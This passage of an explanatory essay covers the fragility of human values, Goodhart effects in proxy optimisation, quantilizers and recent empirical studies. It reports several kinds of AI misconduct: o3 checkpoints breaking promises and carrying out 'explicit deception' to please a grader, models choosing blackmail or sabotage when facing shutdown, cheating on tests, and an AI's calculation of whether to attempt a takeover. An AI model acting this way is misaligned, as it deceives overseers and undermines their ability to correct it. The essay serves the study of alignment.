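Their results cover many kinds of optimiser, including the Boltzmann optimiser used in the railway example. They define an optimiser as a rule that takes the agent's scores, the starting probability of each state and the optimising power k, and returns new probabilities. It has to meet four conditions:

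- When k is zero, the probabilities stay the same.
- As k rises, the average score by the agent's standards never falls.
- As k grows without limit, the chance of a state scoring above any level short of the maximum approaches 1.
- As k grows without limit, the average score approaches the maximum.

If scores have an upper and a lower limit, the last two conditions are equivalent. A machine that goes straight to its highest-scoring state also counts as an optimiser.

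Cross and colleagues call an agent's values *catastrophic* if every such optimiser pushes average true utility towards its lowest possible level as k grows, whatever the starting probabilities. Values are partly catastrophic if true utility always ends up at or below some chosen level. The definition is strict because it excludes values that ruin the world under only some optimisers.

#### A finite number of states

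In the simplest version, the test limits the share of states that the agent scores differently from people. Suppose people don't give any state a perfect score of 1 and don't rate all states the same. A catastrophic agent can then pass if the test allows even one wrong state, because it can score the worst state 1 and every other state correctly. The railway agent, for example, is wrong about one outcome in four, so it passes a test that allows 25 per cent disagreement. Any stricter test would accept only an agent with exactly the right table.

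The result is less bleak if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic agent then has to be wrong about all of those states as well as the terrible one, because an optimiser might settle on any perfect state that still scored 1. This version assumes that people's scores take at least three different values. If people rated two trains going straight at 1.0 instead of 0.9, the agent would need two wrong entries instead of one. People who would be fully satisfied with many different futures are therefore harder to harm by mistake.

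Suppose a state consists of 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the water is drinkable, which gives 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 possible states. If none is perfect, one wrongly valued state is enough for catastrophe, so an agent could value 99.9999 per cent of them correctly and still be catastrophic. Researchers who checked 100,000 states at random would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the error. If 1,000 states were perfect, a catastrophic agent would need 1,001 errors, or about 0.1 per cent of all states.

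Checking every state at one per second would take 12 days. With 60 conditions there are more than 10¹⁸ states, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need over 36 years, even if somebody could supply the right answer for each one.

#### A continuous world

Real states differ by degrees, so Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by n numbers between 0 and 1, which could stand for the positions of its atoms. In this world, the agent passes if the chance that it disagrees with people by more than α about a randomly sampled state is less than β. True utility and the agent's scores both change continuously and cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

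Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic agent can always pass, however small α and β are. The construction has three steps:

1. Start with true utility and trim its highest and lowest values slightly, by no more than half of α. No state now scores exactly 0 or 1, and the trimming is too small for the test to count.
2. At the worst state in the world, add a narrow spike that rises to 1. At some other state, add a narrow spike that falls to 0, so that the scores still cover the whole range.
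3. Make both spikes so thin that the chance of sampling a state inside either of them is less than β.

The tip of the upward spike is now the only state with a score of 1, so a powerful enough optimiser ends up arbitrarily close to the worst state. Such a spike is very easy to miss in a world with many dimensions. If the spike spans a tenth of the world's width in each of 20 dimensions, a uniformly random sample has less than one chance in 10²⁰ of landing inside it.

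The proof assumes that the agent's scores can change as abruptly as necessary. Suppose instead that neither true utility nor the agent's score could change by more than 10 times the distance moved. In a one-dimensional world, researchers could then check points 0.01 apart, and the error anywhere between them would be at most 0.1 more than the error at the nearest checked point. This would limit the error everywhere, so the 2e result would apply. But in 20 dimensions, the same spacing would require about 10⁴⁰ points.

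#### Every attribute included

The proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied leave out some of the attributes that people care about. Cross and colleagues also study *tradeoff proxies*, which include every such attribute and rise with each of them, but trade them off at different rates than true utility does.

Optimising a tradeoff proxy always leads to a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. The set of such states is called the *Pareto frontier*, and it may include states that people would hate. Cross and colleagues prove that a tradeoff proxy can hold true utility at or below a given level if and only if some state on the frontier has true utility that low. The result applies whenever there are limits to how far the attributes can go.

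One example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy cheap ingredients and serve many poor meals, or buy better ones and serve fewer. A proxy for the right tradeoff can score highest at the extreme where the agent serves as many meals as possible and nobody enjoys them.

How wrong the weighting must be to produce an unacceptable outcome depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the square of meals plus the square of satisfaction can be at most 100, and people value a unit of each equally.

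| Weight the agent gives meals, relative to satisfaction | Meals | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 9.81 | 1.96 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 10.1 |

On this frontier, the description of human values can be quite rough. An agent that values meals twice as much as it should loses only about 5 per cent of the best possible true utility.

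Things are different if the frontier is a straight line, so that meals and satisfaction can add up to at most 10. Suppose true utility is the square root of meals plus the square root of satisfaction, which is highest with 5 of each. An agent that adds the two, with 1 per cent more weight on meals, will choose 10 units of meals and no satisfaction, and true utility will fall from 4.47 to 3.16. A more accurate agent that valued each extra meal less than the last would not have done this.

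The ten-needs example has a straight frontier too, since the needs and the steel all draw on the same 100 units. If the company had listed all ten needs but counted a unit of steel as slightly more valuable than a unit of anything else, the machine would have made 100 units of steel and met none of the needs. So for survival, the objective has to include every need and also reflect that no amount of steel makes up for a lack of water.

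### From possible errors to likely ones

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training produces them. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked function as not particularly natural, and they expect that after a demanding test the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people.

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Machine-learning systems seem to favour simple functions, but that is not enough to estimate these probabilities, because a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. The spiked function takes many lines in most languages but one short command in a language designed to include it. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can give a function almost any probability, unless somebody shows which choice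 corresponds to real training.

The likelihood depends on the number of errors, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the best of the 1,048,576 states has a true score of 0.9, and some states, picked at random, have their scores replaced by random numbers between 0 and 1. A single error produces a new highest score only one time in ten, so it is usually harmless. With seven errors, the chance that at least one of them produces a new highest score is just over half. With 100 errors it is practically certain, and the machine will then choose a state more or less at random, even though the description is still 99.99 per cent accurate.

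If the errors were never larger than 0.05, however, no state with a true score below 0.8 could rank first, even if every score were slightly wrong. The frequency of very large errors therefore matters more than the total number of errors.

### Rare but very large errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a proxy score as true utility plus an error, and examines the average true utility of states that score above a threshold. This average depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors are extremely rare in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as a bell curve, and less rare, though still uncommon, in a *heavy-tailed* one.

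Suppose a machine considers a huge number of plans, of which 99 per cent are ordinary, with a true utility of 0, and 1 per cent are excellent, with a true utility of 10. The light-tailed errors in the table follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. For the heavy-tailed errors, the chance of an error above x is ½ × (5 ÷ (5 + x))², and the chance of an error below −x is the same.

| Plans the machine accepts | Share that are excellent, with light-tailed errors | Share that are excellent, with heavy-tailed errors |
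|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 1% |
| Those scoring above 10 | 18% | 8% |
| Those scoring above 20 | 88% | 3% |
| Those scoring above 30 | 99.7% | 2% |
| Those scoring above 100 | Almost 100% | 1.2% |

A plan that scores above 20 is either an excellent plan with an error above 10 or an ordinary plan with an error above 20. If the errors have light tails, the larger error is about 700 times rarer than the smaller one, so most high scores belong to excellent plans even though ordinary plans outnumber them 99 to 1. If the errors have heavy tails, the larger error is less than three times rarer, and nearly all high scores belong to ordinary plans. In that case, raising the score required at first increases the share of excellent plans among those selected, then reduces it until selection is no better than choosing at random.

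Kwa and colleagues prove both results in general, assuming that errors are independent of true utility. If errors have light enough tails and true utility has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true utility of the selected options without limit. If errors have heavy tails and true utility has much lighter ones, raising the threshold eventually returns that average to its value without selection.

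How bad it is to get a result no better than average depends on what the machine is selecting from. An average chatbot answer only disappoints the user, but Critch and Krueger argue that when an AI is choosing among possible states of the Earth, the average could be a state in which nobody can live.

#### Penalties on changing behaviour

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that the usual penalty, KL divergence, may not help if scores are heavy-tailed. One answer in 10,000 with a score of 100,000 adds 10 to the average score, while 99.99 per cent of the model's behaviour stays the same. In theory, a model could get an unlimited average score with almost no penalty and be no more useful than before.

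*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which increases more steeply when a model makes very rare outcomes more common. The paper proves that this penalty limits how far the average score can rise, even when the errors have some kinds of heavy tail.

#### When errors depend on what is being judged

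Kwa and colleagues also tested two of the reward models that developers use to score answers during training, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true utility, and without independence light tails are not enough. In one of their examples, a proxy matches true utility exactly for very good and very bad states but has large errors for middling ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero. At a high threshold, nearly every state that passes is a middling one with a large error in its favour, and raising the threshold doesn't select the best states.

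In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study the common practice of generating N answers and keeping the one that a proxy scores highest. They show that this can do worse than choosing at random if the proxy's errors vary most for bad answers. In simulations with bell-curve errors of this kind, results eventually fell below random choice as N grew, even with a proxy whose ranking accuracy was 83 per cent.

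This pattern of errors seems plausible for human values. People know a lot about ordinary, tolerable ways of living and have recorded them in detail, but they know little about very strange worlds, most of which would be bad for them. A learned description would probably be least accurate about those strange worlds.

Errors in a proxy can do more damage when their distribution has a lighter tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proves that heavier tails favour the strong form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the errors are independent of true utility, and constructs a case in which large errors tend to coincide with low true utility.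 Optimising the proxy then drives true utility to its minimum, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail.

#### Finding the turning point

It would help to know how much optimisation is too much. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose scores follow bell curves, and right answers have the higher average but wrong answers are more spread out. Selecting from more answers helps until the wrong ones catch up, at roughly

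N = exp( (difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

where spread means standard deviation. If right answers score 2 points higher on average and the difference in spreads is 1, the wrong answers catch up at about 7 candidates. If the difference is 0.5 they catch up at about 3,000, and if it is 0.25, at about 80 trillion. A small mistake in measuring the spreads could therefore change a safe amount of selection into a harmful one.

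Testing reveals a problem only if it involves enough selection. Gui and colleagues point out that choosing the best of N answers mostly depends on the top 1/N of the scores. A flaw in the top millionth would hardly show up in a test that picks the best of 1,000 answers.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training never produces exactly the intended objective, because models, data and computing power are always limited. They want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They also suggest that serious harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. The formula from Yano and colleagues supports the claim that the breaking point is hard to find. The claim about the default is weaker, because the theorems allow good outcomes as well as bad ones. When Gui and colleagues examined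 real reward models, they rarely found that more selection did harm, and every harmful case involved writing code. But their tests used no more than a few hundred answers per question, which is far less optimisation than Yudkowsky has in mind.

### Slightly different values

Carlsmith describes the general argument for fragility as a form of Goodhart's law. In familiar situations, true utility and a slightly wrong version of it tend to rise and fall together. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, where this correlation may fail. If it does, a state's having the highest possible score on the slightly wrong version is no evidence of its true utility, and one should expect it to be about as good as a random state. This is what happens to the machine with heavy-tailed errors. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it leaves unexplained when and why the correlation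 fails.

In 2024 he defined fragility as a claim about any two agents whose values would still differ slightly after each had thought them through. The claim is that a future intensely optimised for one agent's values would be worth little by the other's.

This definition also applies to people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most of today's problems, but with control of the universe, a classical utilitarian might fill it with bliss and a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Carlsmith also has friends who would be content to repeat one excellent experience endlessly, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly all value. If small differences are always disastrous, hardly anyone could trust anyone else with that much power. But Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would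 do far better than a paperclip maximiser.

Not all values are fragile in this sense. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied by a paperclip maximiser, though the maximiser would not be satisfied with only one. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering could accept a universe of paperclips or bare rock. An agent that cares even a little about how things go by other agents' standards may leave room for what those agents value.

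#### An AI that is nearly right

Carlsmith thinks paperclips are a misleading example of slightly wrong values, because a wish for paperclips is completely different from human values. He suggests instead imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of what these words mean.

For example, an AI might think that honesty means never saying anything false, and that helping people means getting them to agree that they have been helped. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in everyday use. If the same AI chose what everyone read, it could mislead people by selecting which truths to tell them, and it might lower their expectations if that were easier than solving their problems, though it would not have to do either. Carlsmith finds it much less clear how much optimisation it would take for such an AI to behave very differently from a properly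 helpful and honest one.

Nearly right values, like the slight kindness that Christiano hopes for, seem more likely to keep people alive than to give them a good future. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of harm might not count a comfortable life in a cell as harmful, especially if it had persuaded people to like living that way.

Fragility could also affect whether an AI tries to seize control. If its values and human values are fragile relative to each other, the AI will consider a future run by people nearly worthless. Suppose it values a future under its own control at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. An attempt is then worthwhile above a 10 per cent chance of success if it values a human future at 0.1, but only above a 90 per cent chance if it values that future at 0.9. An AI with nearly right values might therefore be safer because it has less reason to attempt a takeover, though it could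 still attempt one for the extra 0.1 if it were certain to succeed.

#### Would several optimisers do better?

Carlsmith has looked for a good reason to share the common feeling that several powerful AIs would be less dangerous than one, and has found none he considers strong. If one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples and a third wants drawing pins, they might divide the universe between them and fill it with a mixture of things nobody values, which would be no better than filling it with just one of them.

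Having ten AIs instead of one raises the chance that at least one has the right values, but it doesn't raise the average share of resources that goes to good use. Suppose each of the ten has an independent 10 per cent chance of values close enough to ours, and each ends up with a tenth of all resources. The chance that at least one is close enough is 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single AI that controls everything. The average share that goes to good use is a tenth in both cases.

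Whether ten AIs are better than one therefore depends on how much people need. Ten are no better on average if value rises in proportion to resources. But if a tenth of the resources is enough for everyone to live well, having ten AIs raises the chance of a good outcome from 10 to 65 per cent, provided that the other nine leave that tenth alone. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that they might do so if each AI wanted the others to keep control of their own shares. AIs whose values included this kind of respect would not try to optimise everything, so their values would not be fragile in the usual way.

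The ten chances may also be far from independent. AI companies train their systems on much of the same text with similar methods, so the systems could easily share mistakes. If all ten had the same values, the chance that any of them was close enough would be back to 10 per cent.

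## What do today's AI models show?

AI companies train language models on a large share of what people have written, and much of that concerns what people need and want. When asked what people need besides air, food, light and heat, a current model will start with things like drinking water, sanitation, sleep, tolerable air pressure and protection from radiation. If asked for more, it will add dozens of items, such as selenium, an upper limit on temperature, privacy, friends and something to do. The steel company could have got such a list from a model within a minute.

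The model learned these needs from examples rather than having them programmed in one by one, much as Grace expected a system to learn what human flourishing looks like.

### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made one part of the alignment problem look easier than people had expected. He addressed his argument to Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

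A machine that understands human values might not help people learn them, because it could lie or stay silent. Barnett was interested in a function that people can consult, which takes a description of any outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is. MIRI called the search for such a function the *value identification problem*. Getting a machine to pursue the outcomes the function rates highly is a further problem, and Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 had solved it.

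He did claim that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate function, meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. Anyone can describe two outcomes to such a model and ask which is better. If the owner of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump had asked a language model whether he would be happy for an explosion to throw his mother clear of the building, the answer would have been no.

A year later Barnett restated the point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that around 2015 people worried about an AI that would follow its stated goal to a disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. The tests of office agents described earlier mostly support him, although the models sometimes made unauthorised changes.

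Barnett's argument allows for human values to be complex. GPT-4's description of them is spread through an enormous network, and it may be very long. But designers can use a description they could never have written, so its length is less of an obstacle than it was when they would have had to program each value by hand. Barnett concludes that the complexity of value shows little more than that an AI has to learn human values from examples. If he is right, human values could be complex, but their complexity may no longer make alignment much harder.

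### Knowing and caring

MIRI usually replies that getting a machine to know what people want was never the difficulty. MIRI's 2017 research agenda pointed out that people know sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. A machine could likewise know what its designers intended and have no motive to do it. Soares says he has long thought that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and that choosing the goal is a much smaller part.

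Barnett agrees that caring is a separate problem, but he complains that MIRI's researchers used to expect trouble with both and now write as if they had worried only about caring. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and the first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. A year earlier, he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

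Some of the old writing supports MIRI's side. The 2017 agenda compares human intentions to pictures of cats. Nobody can write a rule that recognises a cat, but a program can learn to from examples, and the agenda proposes that machines learn values the same way. In his 2024 note on his wishes essay, Yudkowsky also denies that he had expected a superintelligence to fail at predicting human values.

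Much of the disagreement seems to come from the order in which people expected AI to gain abilities. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a reader's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. On that view, a machine able to explain human values would already be powerful enough to kill everyone, so its explanations would come too late to help. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early. Barnett therefore seems right that specifying values has turned out easier than MIRI expected, but MIRI is right that this does not make it any easier to get an AI to act on those values.

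### What the list is worth

A model's list helps with the survival claim, because the company can turn drinking water, air pressure and the rest into minimum requirements and ask the model what each minimum should be. Such a list lets even careless people avoid most of the mistake of the short order in the steel example, which careful people could always avoid.

The list mostly reflects what people have already found out. A model trained only on the medical literature of 1965 would probably have left selenium out of an intravenous feed, as doctors did at first. Even a complete list of bodily needs would not have stopped oxygen levels from falling in Biosphere 2.

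A list of human needs also has no effect on a machine with a different objective. If the company asks one model for the list and then orders another to maximise steel with floors only for air, food, light and heat, the second machine will still take the water. Someone has to put the first model's answers into the objective, and a maximiser would then search for whatever that model rated highest, including outcomes no person had considered. A model that matches an ordinary person's judgement on ordinary questions could still make large errors about those outcomes.

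How models behave when they have to act is a better guide to what moves them than what they say about human needs.

### Keeping several needs in balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models could look after several needs over a long period. They built four small text simulations based on ideas from biology and economics. At every turn the model read the rules, the full record of earlier turns and a separate score for each objective, then replied with one or two numbers. The two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each did ten runs of 100 turns.

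In one simulation, the model had to keep a single level near its target, as a body does with its temperature, while random changes pushed the level up and down. Both models usually managed this. They did worse with two levels. Each level had a target of 100, and the model lost points whenever either was more than 10 away from its target.

In one run GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 turns, then began adding to one of them on nearly every turn. That level ended 227 above its target. In another run the model added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 at a time, and the level ended almost 11,000 above its target. On the second-to-last turn the model earned 325 points for the amount it added and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

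A third simulation gave the model ten units a turn to divide between two stocks, which started at 110 and 120. Each extra unit in a stock earned fewer points than the one before, and the model lost points for imbalance between the stocks. In one run, GPT-4o mini put everything into the second stock from the sixth turn onwards, although its instructions included a hint about the need for balance. The stocks ended at 125 and 1,105. Under the scoring formula, the added units earned about 236 points, whereas an even balance would have earned 337. The penalty for imbalance on the last turn alone was 489 points.

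In the remaining simulation, the models harvested food that grows back. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini was still taking two, three and four units in a repeating cycle when the food supply was at its maximum.

A badly chosen objective cannot explain the runaway levels, although they look like the work of an optimiser that has one. The steel machine raises its score by taking people's water, whereas GPT-4o mini could see every objective and its behaviour lowered its score enormously. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that nobody could gain points by gaming these simulations. They suggest, among other explanations, that the models copied their own recent actions instead of going back to the instructions. This would explain both the repeated harvests and the runaway levels, but they did not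 test it against the alternatives, which include a habit of maximising picked up in training.

The experiment is weak evidence for the fragility of value, but better evidence that an AI can understand several requirements, meet them all for a while and then stop. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples of failures without overall rates, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. Both models date from 2024, but newer systems still have trouble with longer tasks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *goal drift*, in which an agent departs from its original objective as a task goes on, as a known failure.

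### Learning to please the grader

Researchers have also looked for the damage that a flawed score does when developers optimise hard against it. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. By the large model's standards, the answers first improved and then got worse. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the improvement followed a curve of the form

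d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The improvement peaks at d = α/2β and is gone by d = α/β.

When Gui and colleagues later tested real reward models, as described earlier, they rarely found such harm from picking the best answer. But picking an answer leaves the model unchanged, so unlike training, it can't alter what the model pursues.

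Developers now rely heavily on *reinforcement learning* to train models. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

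*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's o3 model, made two copies of each, and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty, and the other was taught the reverse.

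Both copies then got a coding job and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although the way to finish the job was to break that promise. The table shows how often they broke it, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
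| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty thus depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Neither set of documents made the models less honest than before. Without extra documents, the late checkpoint had already broken its promise close to 87 per cent of the time, and both of the early checkpoint's figures are well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made all the copies think more about honesty.

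The difference also grew on morally unimportant choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leaders and against an invented European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, the results changed much less. The trend was clear in some tests and doubtful in others.

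Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but in three of four tests it failed to show that a model trained to please users preferred users to the grader. They also applied the method to a model trained to cheat on coding tests. On one question of coding style, this model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For a second model, the figures were 15 and 2.

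This is the most direct evidence for MIRI's reply to Barnett. In one run, chosen by the researchers as an example, the late checkpoint stated that OpenAI's leaders regard any broken commitment as a serious failure. Having identified what its developers wanted, it still carried out a plan it had described as "explicit deception".

More hopefully, the same checkpoint kept its promise in 91 per cent of runs when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this behaves well if its grader is good and it believes it is being graded. The grader's judgement, including its errors, then acts as a proxy for human values.

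These checkpoints had received no safety training, so they show what training for ability can do on its own, not how OpenAI's finished products behave. But some finished products also cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software.

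### How far good training carries

Safety training is meant to give a model values that hold in situations the training never covered. But in 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail in fictional dilemmas, for example when an engineer was about to shut the model down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all the examples that taught Claude 4 to be harmless were conversations without tools, while the dilemmas gave the model tools such as email.

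They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of further training and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Sizes in the table are in tokens, short pieces of text that average a little less than a word.

| Extra training | Size | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
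| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve something worthwhile, and the AI only gives its opinion. These examples worked just as well as the others, although there were far fewer of them and they were much less like the test. Much depended on the examples' quality. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left this step out, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent.

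In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model learns only the particular behaviour in its examples. A model that had learned only not to blackmail engineers would not have benefited from examples of how to advise a user. The model seems to have learned something more general, roughly as Grace's view would predict.

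The same study also shows how narrow the effects of training can be. Like the heating company with its survey, Anthropic had a problem with its test. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test results, but not the results of separate audits that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

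In the test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Its good behaviour seems to have come partly from playing a character.

Kutasov and colleagues were assessing their own company's products. They acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out other situations in which Claude would do harm, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

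Jack Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a more pessimistic summary in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that generalised well after trying several that did not. A developer can't easily tell which kind of method it has used without testing the model in a new setting.

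### Broad values or too little pressure?

On one reading of this evidence, the values that models learn are broad, and small errors in them seldom matter. Some of the people most worried about AI accept much of this. evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. He compares what Claude 3 Opus would want if it could think its values through with what an average person would want. He finds it a close call but would probably choose Claude, which is surprising if human values are fragile.

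On the other reading, the models behave well because nobody has yet optimised hard enough to expose the gaps in their values, as with the railway agent at low power. A language model that drafts emails or repairs code chooses among a fairly small number of ordinary actions, and people can reject the bad ones. It could therefore produce decent emails whether its values were nearly right or badly wrong.

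Both readings predict that today's models will mostly behave well, so their good behaviour is weak evidence for either. It would be more informative to know whether a model with good values keeps them as it is trained further for ability. Højmark and colleagues found that such training made o3 more attentive to its grader, but those checkpoints had no safety training to counteract it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that stage also rewarded harmless behaviour. Neither experiment gave a model good values and then trained it for a long time on tasks that rewarded something else.

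Anthropic's released models come closer to such a test, because the company trains them for ability as well as safety. Claude Opus 4.5 made no harmful choices in the dilemmas. The incidents Lindsey describes are evidence in the other direction, though they don't show whether the models' values were slightly wrong, or mostly right but poorly connected to their actions.

The evidence about what models know better supports the first reading. Models have a broad and fairly accurate idea of what people care about, and they do not fit the old picture of a machine that overlooks drinking water because nobody mentioned it. The evidence about their motives is mixed, and the trend in o3's training is a reason to expect more trouble as developers use more reinforcement learning. There is no behavioural evidence about a model that could reshape the world, since no model has had that power.

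The steel company therefore can't use a model's list of human needs to tell whether the model cares about people, because a model that cared only about its grade would also give a full and correct list.

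## Does weaker optimisation or continued human correction prevent the damage?

The damage requires both an imperfect objective and strong optimisation, so an objective that leaves out drinking water does little harm if the machine pursues it only weakly. The steel company could leave the objective as it is and have the machine pursue it less strongly, or keep the power to correct the machine as it runs.

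*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a small example in which a language model can give three answers to a question. A reward model scores each answer, but 40 per cent of the score depends on something irrelevant.

| Answer | How often the model normally gives it | True acceptability | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
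| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is a fairly good guide to the model's normal answers, because it ranks the first answer above the second, and the third is rare. But a model that maximises the score always gives the third answer, so average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.40. If the model instead chose at random from the highest-scoring half of its normal answers, it would give the first answer 96 per cent of the time, and average acceptability would be 0.88. In this case, a little optimisation gives better results than none, and much better results than maximising the score.

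### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016) that powerful machines should choose in this way. A *quantilizer* starts with a range of actions that people trust and a probability for each, such as the actions a person might take in the machine's place and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by how well they meet its objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the original probabilities. It imitates people when q is 100 per cent, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions a person might take.

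Taylor's main result limits how much harm a quantilizer can do, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted range, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm the action does.

1. The quantilizer gives no probability to actions outside the top fraction q. To make the remaining probabilities add up to one, it divides them by q. So Q(a) is at most p(a)/q for every action.
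2. The expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions, which is therefore at most the sum of p(a) × c(a) ÷ q.
3. The sum of p(a) × c(a) is the expected harm of the trusted range, so

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted range

Suppose the trusted range is the set of plans experienced steel managers might draw up, and one plan in a million would take everyone's drinking water. If that plan makes the most steel, a maximiser will always choose it. A quantilizer with q at 1 per cent will choose it at most 100 times as often as the managers would, which is at most one time in ten thousand.

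The table shows what the company gains by lowering q. It assumes that the steel output of the managers' plans follows a bell curve.

| Fraction q | Average output, in standard deviations above the managers' average | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
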